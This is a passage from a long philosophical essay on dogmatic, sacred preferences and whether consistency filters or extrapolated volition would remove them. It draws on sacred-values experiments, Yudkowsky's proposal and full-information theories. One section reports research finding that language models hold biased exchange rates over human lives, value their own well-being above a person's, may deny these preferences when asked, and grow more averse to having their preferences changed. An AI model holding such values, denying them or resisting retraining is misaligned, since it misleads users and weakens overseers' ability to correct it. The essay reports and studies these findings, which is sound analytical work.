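| Basic | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees, and there are two states |
| With a material benefit | The same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, and Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

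The material benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who weren't absolutists, but increased both among absolutists. Among absolutists, the symbolic concession cut settlers' odds of expressing intense support for violence to about a quarter of those under the basic deal, and roughly halved students' odds of intense anger and disgust. It didn't make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they probably weren't reacting to a better chance of peace.

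Ginges and colleagues describe the reaction to material benefits as irrational, but none of the four axioms requires people to prefer a deal that includes more money. A settler could assign a utility of 100 to keeping the land, 2 to giving it up in return for a sacrifice by the other side, 1 to giving it up under the basic deal and 0 to selling it. A settler with these utilities would rank keeping the land first and fit the pattern in the experiment. Similarly, the believer might think it disgraceful to drop the rite for a merchant's coins but only unfortunate to drop it in a famine.

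Calling the second deal a sale explains some of the results better than others. In another set of deals, the added benefit for settlers was a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism, and absolutists reacted badly to that as well. They may have seen accepting this benefit as selling the land too, but the experiment doesn't show whether they did. It also can't show that any one person was inconsistent, because nobody rated two versions of the same deal. To test whether a settler's preferences are cyclic, we would have to ask her to compare all the deals with one another.

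### Coherence in language models

A long series of comparisons is much easier to put to a language model than to a settler. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models by having them choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 500 short descriptions written for the study, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each model was usually asked each question ten times, and the order of the two options was swapped.

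Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, Mazeika and colleagues assigned each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, for example, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. They chose the numbers that best fitted some of a model's answers and checked how well those numbers predicted the rest. The better the predictions, the more the model's answers resemble those of someone with a utility function.

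Larger models were more coherent. The predictions were more accurate for them, and cycles among three outcomes were rarer, with a probability below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

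These results describe averages over many answers. Some models kept choosing whichever option came first when they had no clear preference. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference, because such a model picks each outcome half the time across both orders. The utility functions fit the answers better on that assumption, but someone who judged each answer separately would find more inconsistency.

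Many of the preferences were objectionable. To compare the value of different lives, Mazeika and colleagues asked about various numbers of people in each group, fitted a curve to the utilities, and calculated which numbers had equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. These rates come from fitted curves, not direct offers, and the same model may deny having such preferences when asked. A test that included its denials could detect a conflict, but dropping the denials and keeping the ranking would resolve it.

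We can't tell from one model's exchange rates whether values get better or worse as coherence rises, but Mazeika and colleagues also took measurements across many models, and the results differ by value. More capable models were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring. The models' moderate preference for other kinds of power didn't change with capability. Larger models were more averse to futures in which their own strongest preferences had changed. This stated preference doesn't show that any model would resist retraining, but it increased along with coherence and resembles the second part of dogmatic commitment, the unwillingness to give up a doctrine.

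All the models in the study came out before 2025. The newer GPT-5.4 still often failed the test by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, which checks whether a model responds consistently to larger amounts of something good. Avoiding cycles is easier than passing this test, so the low rate of cycles in the earlier study doesn't show that large models are coherent in every sense.

Mazeika and colleagues also deliberately changed a model's preferences. They had a language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's votes. On held-out questions, the trained model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. It acted on its new preferences nearly as often as it had acted on its old ones, giving its highest-utility answer to 30.0% of open-ended questions, down from 36.6%. The model's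 earlier preferences did not prevent this change, and their coherence did not determine which new ones the researchers chose.

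## What would a consistency filter do to extrapolated human preferences?

People who hold something sacred often contradict themselves in experiments, but they could usually remove the contradiction and keep the doctrine. People who have thought much harder than anyone does in an experiment may be able to do the same. Some proposals would have a powerful AI act on extrapolated preferences, meaning what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. To check whether extrapolation would remove dogma, as one might hope, we can write the procedure down and apply it to some believers.

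### The filter, step by step

1. List everything the person wants.
2. Correct any false beliefs she has about the facts.
3. Ask what justifies each want, and keep asking until the answer is something she wants for its own sake.
4. Discard the wants that rest on an error, and repair any contradictions among the others.
5. Keep the rest.

The filter should include step 2, because a filter that ignored the facts would let almost any superstition through. Step 2 isn't strictly a consistency requirement, though, since a false belief can fit with everything else a person thinks.

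Step 3 assumes that people want some things as means to others. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have this structure, and that we can therefore infer many of a person's values from a few others. But the questions have to stop somewhere, or we would discard the wish for food too.

Suppose a farmer, an elder and the devout believer all want the community to keep the rite. The farmer cares only about food, so he assigns a utility of 1 to any outcome in which people eat and 0 to the others. He thinks the chance of food is 80% with the rite and 40% without it. In fact the rite doesn't affect the weather, and it uses up grain, so the true chances are 60% and 70%. Once we correct his beliefs, his expected utility is 0.6 if the community keeps the rite and 0.7 if it drops it, so he now wants to drop it, although his utilities haven't changed.

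The elder also cares only about food, but she gives probability 1 to the claim that the rite prevents famine. Evidence can't move her. By the usual rule for learning from evidence, the new probability of a claim H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

If H has probability 1, then P(H and E) equals P(E), so the probability of H given E is also 1. Someone who is only 90% sure of H starts with odds of 9 to 1. Suppose he sees a record of good harvests in a town that gave up the rite, and such a record is ten times as likely if the rite does nothing. His odds fall to 9 to 10, or about 47%. A second such record lowers them to 9 to 100, or about 8%. The elder can read both records and remain certain without breaking any of the four axioms.

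The result therefore depends on how we carry out step 2. If we show the elder the evidence and wait, she will go on wanting the rite. But if we ask what she would want if she *knew* the truth, we replace her belief, and she then agrees with the farmer. Yudkowsky (2004) describes this kind of replacement in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, where in principle we reach into a person's mind, insert new knowledge and see what she decides.

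The devout believer scores the outcomes 101, 100, 1 and 0. Replacing false beliefs with true ones does not change her scores, because she already knows the true odds of a good harvest. When we ask what the rite is for, she says she wants it for its own sake. We find no contradiction among her wants, so the filter leaves her preferences unchanged.

Someone who wants the rite only because a god commanded it is harder to classify. If there is no such god, his desire rests on an error, like the farmer's. Whoever runs the filter has to decide whether the god exists or leave that question to the AI. Yudkowsky is content to leave it open, and says of an imaginary scripture that if it really is the source of all goodness, his proposal already allows for that.

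### When a means turns into an end

The farmer may say he wants to keep the rite even after hearing the correction. If we believe him, the rite is now one of his ends, and the filter can no longer remove it. Whether we should believe him depends on how he came to say it.

He may have valued the rite for its own sake all along. Suppose he always assigned the rite itself a value of 0.2 and food a value of 1. While he believed that the rite brought food, both reasons favored keeping it, so he never had to separate them. After his belief is corrected, keeping the rite is worth 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and dropping it is worth 0.7, so he still wants to keep it. If he had valued the rite at only 0.05, he would drop it with some regret.

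He may instead be rationalizing, perhaps because he can't bear to think that he wasted thirty years of grain, or because he dislikes the neighbors who were right about the weather. Or he may really change. He keeps going to the rite for the company, and a few years later he finds that he loves it.

Two questions distinguish these cases:

| | Did he prefer KF to DF before the correction? | Would he want the rite if his pride and resentment faded? |
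|---|---|---|
| Report | Yes | Yes |
| Rationalization | No | No |
| Real change | No | Yes |

Yudkowsky asks a question similar to the one in the last column about Fred, a man who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Suppose we looked inside Fred's mind and found that he simply hates Steve and made up this reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow into "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody. If we predict what he would think with less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the sense that matters.

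Fred's plan conflicts with his own standards, because he disapproves of killing from hatred. A farmer who sees nothing wrong with keeping a rite out of pride has no such conflict. We could still discard the farmer's wish to keep the rite because it comes from pride, but we would be applying our standard rather than his.

Fred's example also shows that a want can persist after the person discovers the mistake it began with. His people are wrong about celestial beings, and Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to become one will grow stronger even after he learns this. Yudkowsky counts the wish as genuine. The farmer who comes to love the rite after learning that it doesn't bring food is in much the same position.

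For real changes, we must also choose which time's preferences the filter uses. It removes the rite if we judge the farmer by what he wanted just before the correction, but keeps it if we judge him by what he wants some years later. A rule against all ends that began as means would be hard to accept, since many people take up a trade for the money and come to care about doing it well. If we look only at how the farmer's present wants fit together, we can't tell the three cases apart, because in each he now says he wants both the rite and food.

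### Yudkowsky's proposal

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposes a goal for a superintelligence, assuming someone has already worked out how to give it one. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrong and asks for box A. Giving him box A would not help him, because he wants the diamond. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*. The farmer makes the same mistake as Fred when he asks for the rite because he wants food.

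To find people's volitions in harder cases, Yudkowsky would have the AI predict what they would want under four improvements:

- *They knew more.* Fred learns where the diamond is.
- *They thought faster*, which he stretches to include thinking better. Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would find a simpler one after another week's thought.
- *They were more the people they wished they were.* Fred loses the hatred he disapproves of.
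- *They had grown up farther together.* The AI predicts how people would develop in one another's company, and not alone in a padded cell.

People also have some say over the procedure. The AI should use only those desires that a person would want it to use.

Since such predictions can go wrong, Yudkowsky proposes three measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how far to trust them. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the prediction to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree with it, at a medium distance you would need a long education first, and at a long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

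The elder may well be muddled. Yudkowsky describes a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. An elder who won't discuss the weather but would be bewildered by a famine after a properly performed rite is muddled in the same way. The devout believer expects some hungry years and accepts them, so she wouldn't be bewildered. She does well on all three measures. Her preferences are predictable and consistent, and extrapolation changes them so little that she would recognize the result at once.

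Muddled preferences also don't disqualify anyone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings. Refusing to deal with him, or giving him a topping he likes less than any of the three, would be unhelpful. We could instead let him pick from all three at once, or work out what he would ask for after someone explained the circle to him. If his answer depended too much on the explanation, we could go back to letting him pick. We could help the believer with cyclic preferences over three plans in the same way. She might choose the full rite if she saw all three plans together.

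### What the word "coherent" refers to

In the proposal's name, "coherent" refers mainly to agreement between people. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, when those volitions are not muddled or spread on the matter and no strong disagreement opposes them. Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes his later clarification that the name means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition and keep options open elsewhere, not that the whole volition has to be coherent. In the same clarification, he applies the idea even to a single extrapolated person, who might develop in several directions.

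People can each have consistent preferences and still disagree with one another. In a community of fifty devout believers and fifty humanitarians, all with perfectly consistent preferences, everyone would rank KF first, but they would split evenly over whether KH or DF is better. On Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should therefore help the community grow enough grain for both the rite and food, but it should not decide what happens in a famine. Requiring more consistency would not resolve the disagreement, because all hundred people are already fully consistent.

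People with inconsistent preferences can also agree. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would not want to be turned into paperclips, whatever they think about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

### How the weights treat a dogmatist

In the original rules for measuring agreement, a wish counts for more if people hold it with stronger emotion or "more settled philosophy", and opposition counts for less if it is muddled. Yudkowsky writes that a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10%.

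He gives no formula, but we can illustrate the effect with an invented one that multiplies the number of people on each side by the strength of their preference, then halves the total if they are muddled. Suppose 60 people prefer DF, the food, with a strength of 1, and 10 devout believers prefer KH, the rite, with a strength of 4. If neither side is muddled, DF wins by 60 to 40. If the 60 have never thought the matter through and keep contradicting themselves, their total falls to 30, and KH wins by 40 to 30. Consistency then helps the believers in the kind of case where we hoped it would count against them.

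Ten settled humanitarians would have the same advantage over 60 muddled believers. In practice, though, both this rule and repairing a cycle by keeping the strongest or most settled preferences are likely to favor firmly held doctrines. Many people who just want everyone to have enough to eat have never worked out what they would give up for it.

Other rules limit what the believers could do with this advantage. Yudkowsky wants countering an agreement to be easier than creating one, and he would require much more consensus for steering people into a narrow future than for steering them away from one. Ten believers might therefore stop the AI from abolishing the rite but fail to make it impose the rite on everyone. The people who would go hungry could object just as strongly to an imposed rite, since few people have muddled preferences about eating.

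The weights in the proposal are also provisional. Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky added second thoughts to the text. He decided that the AI's first task is only to ask what kind of arrangement people would want, which may look nothing like his. He moved the rules about coherence and influence to a list of features that a pleasant future might have. They could still appear in the starting procedure, but only if they didn't make it too hard to change. He worried that compromise would be almost impossible to remove if people had to compromise on how to remove it, so he wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. That would take some protection away from a small group of dogmatists, but it would give a large group more power.

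### Growing up together, and wishing to be better

Yudkowsky relies more on the effect people have on one another than on consistency. He points out that hatreds tend to cancel. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis pull in opposite directions, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King each loved everyone, so their wishes add up. Suppose the next valley has its own rite, and each community wants to suppress the other's. Their wishes about rites cancel, but their shared wish for people to eat remains.

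Cancellation helps a good deal against actual fanatics, because many of them regard one another as enemies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6 to 12% of the world, could count as ideological fanatics. The estimate is rough and rests mostly on surveys about support for violence. It happens to be close to Yudkowsky's 10%, but it combines opposing groups, including religious fundamentalists, extreme nationalists and revolutionary communists. The devout believer is harder to cancel out because she doesn't object to the next valley's rite. If several doctrines each put their own rite before food and tolerated the others, their followers could all agree that rites come before food.

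The wish to be a better person is also meant to help, and it would have saved Steve, but people differ about what would make them better. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that many fanatics would wish to be more devout and unwavering, not more reflective. Its example is a theocratic ruler who gains control of a superintelligent AI in 2040, after a lifetime of torturing and executing people for his religion. To learn the truth, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities, and it is far from clear that an AI acting on his idealized wishes would tell him.

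Letting people choose which of their desires to include could make matters worse. Suppose a devout woman often pities the hungry but regards her pity as a temptation. She gives the rite 2 units and food 1 unit, but wishes she cared only about the rite. If the AI leaves out her pity at her request, her extrapolated preferences will be those of an extreme believer, though she is now a mild one. This change has the same form as Fred's loss of hatred, but we approve of his and not hers because we think pity is better than hatred.

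It is uncertain how common such people are. The essay on fanaticism cites surveys in which 30% of Americans say they would side with their religion if it conflicted with science, and over 90% of Pakistanis say that religion is always right in such conflicts. But these people answered while believing that their religion is true. The elder would answer the same way, yet adding one fact to her beliefs would change her mind, so the surveys don't show how many respondents resemble her and how many resemble the devout believer.

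### Dennis and the cautious terrorists

Yudkowsky also considers people who would reject the whole procedure, such as Dennis, who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky tells anyone who takes up Dennis's cause that he will delete their name from their advice before reading it. They can't advise him to give the world to them, so they have to recommend a general policy, and nobody would recommend giving the world to whoever asks for it. The reply works because Dennis's demand depends on his being Dennis. The devout believer, like Hare's fanatic, can delete every name and still recommend that the community keep its rite, because her demand doesn't depend on who she is.

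Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers are closer to her. He supposes that they have the usual al-Qaeda morals but are also brilliant, careful and afraid of ruining the future of Islam through some mistake they can't see. So they ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. The only advice he might accept is advice that he would also want them to follow. They therefore tell him not to trust his present self, to extrapolate what he would think if he were wiser, and to include everyone in the world in the extrapolation. They expect everyone to accept Islam eventually, and Yudkowsky can accept the same procedure even though he expects a different result.

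*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticizes this story for assuming, wrongly in its view, that people's moralities rest on a shared human core. It reads the story as one in which the fundamentalists and the atheist discover that they agree on a single extrapolated volition of humankind. Yudkowsky's claim is narrower, since his characters agree on a procedure but expect different results from it. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but trust the same experimental method. The analogy may not hold, because an electron has a mass whatever the scientists think, while there may be no fact for the procedure to find about whether the rite matters more than food.

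The terrorists also agree only because they fear being wrong, and a dogmatist has no such fear. Suppose the devout believer controls the AI and can guarantee KH, which is worth 100 to her. If she lets everyone's extrapolated wishes decide instead, she expects the community to eat, but she may lose the rite. She will do this only if she thinks the rite has at least a 99% chance of surviving, which is her breaking point.

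She might still agree to the procedure because her position is weak. If she has a 10% chance of controlling the AI, and thinks the rite would disappear if she failed, fighting for control gives the rite about a 10% chance of surviving. Extrapolating everyone's preferences might raise that to 30%, so she would accept it. People prefer a vote to a war they expect to lose for the same reason, and she has that reason only as long as she expects to lose.

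### A majority with bad wishes

The procedure could also work as designed and produce something terrible. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80% might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. None of the voters would suffer from this rule. The 80% might also vote to exclude the 20% from later decisions. He calls this "a real possibility".

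He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the AI. Even if some right is inalienable whatever anyone thinks of it, the AI has to learn about it from somebody, and other people may disagree. Writing in their own list would be another way for the programmers to take over the world, and he wouldn't want the al-Qaeda programmers to do that. He also expects that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that people's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway. The devout believer is protected from exclusion for the same reason as everyone else, because a rule against her doctrine would also be something the programmers imposed.

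He does allow a way to stop: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The programmers can refuse to run the procedure, or they can appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. If the answer is no, they may try a slightly different procedure, such as starting from an idealized human with an initial push toward altruism. He would allow about three tries, because someone who kept trying until they liked the outcome would in effect be choosing the outcome.

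A Last Judge might well stop a future in which people starve for a ritual, but would do so because starvation is horrible, not because anyone's wishes were inconsistent. Horror is also an unreliable guide. Yudkowsky notes that even most abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, so a judge from their time might have stopped a better world. He was unsure whether the plan would need a judge.

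Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard, in which the AI's builders get a separate extrapolated vote that can only accept or reject the result for everyone. If they reject it, the AI runs the extrapolation again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. Arbital defends this as poetic justice, since someone who thinks it acceptable to disregard others can hardly complain when they disregard him.

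The fallback would remove a believer who would impose the rite without considering anyone else. It would also remove a humanitarian who cared about neither his neighbors' wishes nor their welfare and wanted people fed only because he disliked the sight of hunger. It might not remove the devout believer, who gives some weight to food and might find out what her neighbors want before overruling them. The fallback therefore excludes people for how they would use power rather than for inconsistency.

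Much also depends on how the extrapolated people bargain. In one model that Arbital discusses, they negotiate, and a randomly chosen person decides everything if they fail to agree. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection to this model from Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the talks fail, the others face a 99% chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −100, for an expected value of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. That is worse than getting nothing, which is worth 0, so the 1% can demand everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use this fallback for the negotiation. The 1% could satisfy all four axioms, so a consistency filter wouldn't necessarily exclude them.

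### Would reflection make people agree?

Many of these dangers would shrink if people's values converged as they learned and thought more. Yudkowsky had some reasons to expect this. People often disagree because they have different beliefs about the facts, have missed a better solution, or act on impulses they would rather not have. The farmer and the humanitarian disagree about the rite because they have different beliefs about the odds, and they stop disagreeing once they both know them.

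Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the most detailed recent case against relying on convergence. It grants that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without sharing any ultimate aims. As technology makes them plentiful, people will turn to what they want for its own sake, and they may differ a great deal about that. For example, the believers and humanitarians agree that a bigger harvest would be good, but the believers may want to spend the surplus on a thousand more rites.

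Forethought also warns that people's views may be similar only because nobody has reflected much. Two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will still be near each other after ten meters, but far apart after a hundred miles. Existing agreement can also come from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president announced a revelation, but the federal government had been pressing it to do so for years. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, which shows that doctrines can change but isn't evidence that reflection changed this one.

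People may also restrict how they reflect. Forethought suggests that some will accept only reflection that cannot lead them away from a starting belief, such as a religious one, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. The devout believer could get excellent advice from a superintelligent adviser without threatening the doctrine, by asking how best to keep the rite but never whether to keep it.

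Whether there are objective moral facts makes less difference than we might expect. If there are, Forethought thinks people are more likely to come to believe them, but the truth may look so strange that they avoid learning it or don't act on it. If there aren't, resolving inconsistencies and factual disagreements is "greatly underpowered" as a way to guarantee agreement. People would still have to decide which of two conflicting preferences to give up, how much to trust their intuitions, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Some might not care much about consistency. Michael Smith came to a similar conclusion about his two ideal philosophers, who never agree.

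In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which we can replace without contradiction to get a different geometry. They would instead assume that disagreement lasts, and ask how people can live together. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise already let people with incompatible beliefs do this. Leibo and colleagues also doubt the distinction between fact and opinion, though the argument doesn't need this. They grant that better information can resolve some disputes, and the farmer's is one of them.

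None of this refutes Yudkowsky's proposal, because he never promised that people would agree. He says humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, in which case the AI should shut down safely rather than force an answer. Arbital adds that failing to find agreement on *anything*, even on not being eaten by paperclip maximizers, would suggest that the extrapolation method was badly chosen. But the AI can do less for people when they agree on less. *An even deeper atheism* raises the possibility that people's values differ enough to diverge even on reflection. *Positive Alignment* (2026) avoids the issue by not assuming that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint, and aims to help many people pursue different goals.

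Reflection can help people who never come to share the same values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values if the process isn't too burdensome, and that doing so can turn a conflict in which one side's gain is the other's loss into one where both can gain. Suppose the believer reflects on the rite and finds that she cares about the singing and the procession, and hardly at all about burning the grain. The community can then have what she values and still eat. But she can discover this only if she treats her present utilities as a first guess that she may need to revise, which a dogmatist won't do. Even a believer who is willing to revise them might find that burning the grain is what she values most about the rite.

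*Position* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's proposal still makes what people would want the test of what is right, however much we idealize them. If idealized people endorsed some kindly deception, the AI would deceive. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even extrapolated wants can't override, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs these to succeed. The floor would stop priests from lying about the harvest or seizing grain against the law, but it would not stop a devout believer who tells everyone exactly how many people will go hungry, follows every rule, and votes to keep the rite.

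## What must be added to consistency to exclude a doctrine?

A procedure needs more than consistency and correct facts to exclude the devout believer's preference for KH (hunger with the rite) over DF (food without it). Philosophers and economists have suggested considering how vivid experience affects a preference, where it came from, whether the person could ever give it up, and what it is a preference for. A more recent proposal leaves people's preferences as they are and has people negotiate rules for AI systems.

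### Facing the facts

People often know a fact without its affecting what they want, as when a smoker can recite the risks of smoking while lighting a cigarette. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test, called cognitive psychotherapy, that would give facts more influence on desires. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that the person repeatedly pictures the information relevant to a desire, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. The desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational otherwise.

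Brandt wanted only facts and logic to influence the result. He ruled out evaluative language, rewards, punishments, artificially induced moods and appeals to anyone's prestige. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) says that the person may draw on logic, publicly accessible evidence and whatever the science of the day accepts.

Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes the kinds of desire that Brandt expected to fade with reflection. Some rest on false beliefs. Others come from advertising or cultural bias, such as a dislike of a humble job one has never tried. Someone once bitten by a dog may generalize and avoid all dogs, and someone who grew up poor may spend his life accumulating money. Piper doubts that reflection would cure the person who grew up poor, since he may look back on his poverty and congratulate himself on his wealth. A believer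 who survived a famine as a child might likewise be proud that her family kept the rite through it.

Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that reflection would actually diminish it. He did not count every desire that enough reflection could conceivably weaken, because that would make a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother irrational. Suppose the believer spends every evening for a year picturing a hungry family, and the rite's value to her falls from 100 units to 40 while food stays at 1. We would discard 60 units, and she would still put the rite first. Her ordering would change only if the rite became worth less than food. That could happen, but she must also picture the facts in the rite's favor, such as the comfort it gives to the dying, and these may strengthen her desire.

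Her desire may also survive any amount of reflection. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that reflection would not remove them, and he classified these as rational. Sennett finds it hard to believe that the desire to drink is rational in an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. He suggests that desires that reflection cannot change might be neither rational nor irrational. The believer's desire for the rite could be one of these, but so could the humanitarian's desire for people to eat.

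The test might also remove desires we would rather keep. A surgeon who repeatedly pictured everything that can go wrong in an operation might no longer want to operate. Brandt called the process value-free, but it assumes that calm attention to public evidence is a better guide to what is worth wanting than music, incense and the company of other worshippers. A priest could reply that people appreciate the rite properly only when they are in awe.

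### Advice from a better-informed self

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defense attorney, not the accused. Full-information theories apply the same idea to a whole life. They hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in thought and imagination, all the lives open to her. *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) calls this fully informed self an Ideal Advisor. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) counts Sidgwick, Rawls, Hare, Harsanyi and Brandt among the supporters of such theories.

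Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommended theories of this kind as a promising basis for the goals of a very powerful AI. They feared that an AI meant to satisfy people's desires might rewire everyone to be content lying quietly on the ground.

The believer's adviser would know what it is like to starve beside the temple and to eat well in a town that has forgotten the rite. She might recommend the town, but Rosati doubts that people have to care what their advisers want. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, an adviser may need feelings that the person lacks in order to understand every option, and may then want things that mean nothing to the person. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it. Similarly, the believer may think an adviser who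 enjoys life without the rite has given in to temptation.

Rosati also questions whether such an adviser is possible. Suppose someone must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either one requires being a certain sort of person, and an adviser who could be both sorts might have no character of her own on which to base a preference. The same difficulty arises with a choice between unquestioning devotion and cheerful doubt. If the adviser tries doubt first, it will affect how devotion feels to her. If she then forgets what doubt was like, she can't compare the two.

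Norlin replies that Rosati never shows the adviser is impossible, and that her objections apply only to an adviser who knows everything. We could instead imagine the believer with as much knowledge as she can take in. But this adviser would be very similar to the believer herself, who already knows the odds and puts the rite first.

Sobel argued earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the whole approach is unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes his point that the human limitations the theory removes help shape our capacity to value things as we do. Giving up grain means a great deal to people who can starve. An adviser without human limits might not understand why anyone would burn grain for a god, but she also might not understand why bread matters so much.

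By 2009, Sobel was defending idealizing desires against the philosopher David Enoch. Enoch compares it to changing a watch's battery, which makes sense because the watch should show the right time, and the right time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's desires are what *make* things good for her, they have no independent answer to match, so Enoch asks why we should improve them. He and other critics suspect philosophers of idealizing desires to get the answers they already wanted. Sobel replies that information lets a person want an option for what it is really like. To find out which ice cream you like best, a tester might clean your palate between flavors and vary the order, without knowing which one you will prefer.

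In the believer's case, this defense makes full information an unreliable way to exclude a doctrine. If we choose the procedure without looking at the result, she may pass. If we instead keep adding experiences until she gives up the rite, we are using our own opinion of it to decide when to stop.

### Where a want came from

A critic might say that the believer wants the rite only because priests trained her to want it. The political theorist Steven Lukes described getting other people to have the desires you want them to have as the supreme exercise of power. Jon Elster quotes him in a chapter of Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), but doubts that rulers can do this deliberately. Elster is more interested in people who unconsciously adapt their wants to what they can get, like the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

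Elster suggests two ways to rule out adaptation. If someone wants to do a thing and is free not to do it, a lack of alternatives can't explain the want. Also, a change in the available options should not reverse a person's preference between two things. He imagines a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, and would much rather be neither. Once inside the camp, the civilian comes to prefer being a guard even to being free.

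Suppose the believer moves to a city without a temple, where only DF and DH are possible. If she comes to prefer DF to KH there, but prefers KH again when she goes home, she is adapting to her circumstances, and we would discard her preference. If she still prefers KH after years in the city, her preference passes the test. The test therefore tends to exclude the doctrines of adaptable people and keep those of dogmatists.

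Someone who passes may still have acquired the want in some other objectionable way. Elster admits that he can't provide a criterion for which wants are autonomous, and a rule against indoctrination needs one. Parents teach children to share their food the same way priests teach the rite, with stories, songs and shows of approval or disappointment, long before the children can judge for themselves. If we discard everything people learned this way, the humanitarian may lose his compassion. If we discard only what teachers instilled for their own benefit, we exclude what a priest teaches if he eats the offerings, but not if he starves with everyone else. We could say that lessons in compassion are education and lessons in the rite are indoctrination, but our only reason would be that we think compassion is better.

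### A father's love

Another rule would discard any want that no argument could shift, whatever its origin. It would remove every dogmatic commitment, but it would also remove love of one's children, which likewise has causes that nobody chose and resists argument. A father who hears proof that the girl next door is kinder and cleverer than his daughter doesn't transfer his love to her.

We can even give him the believer's utilities:

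| Father's outcome | Believer's outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both girls eat | KF | 101 |
| Only his daughter eats | KH | 100 |
| Only the other girl eats | DF | 1 |
| Neither girl eats | DH | 0 |

If both of them would keep these preferences whatever anyone told them, the rule removes both.

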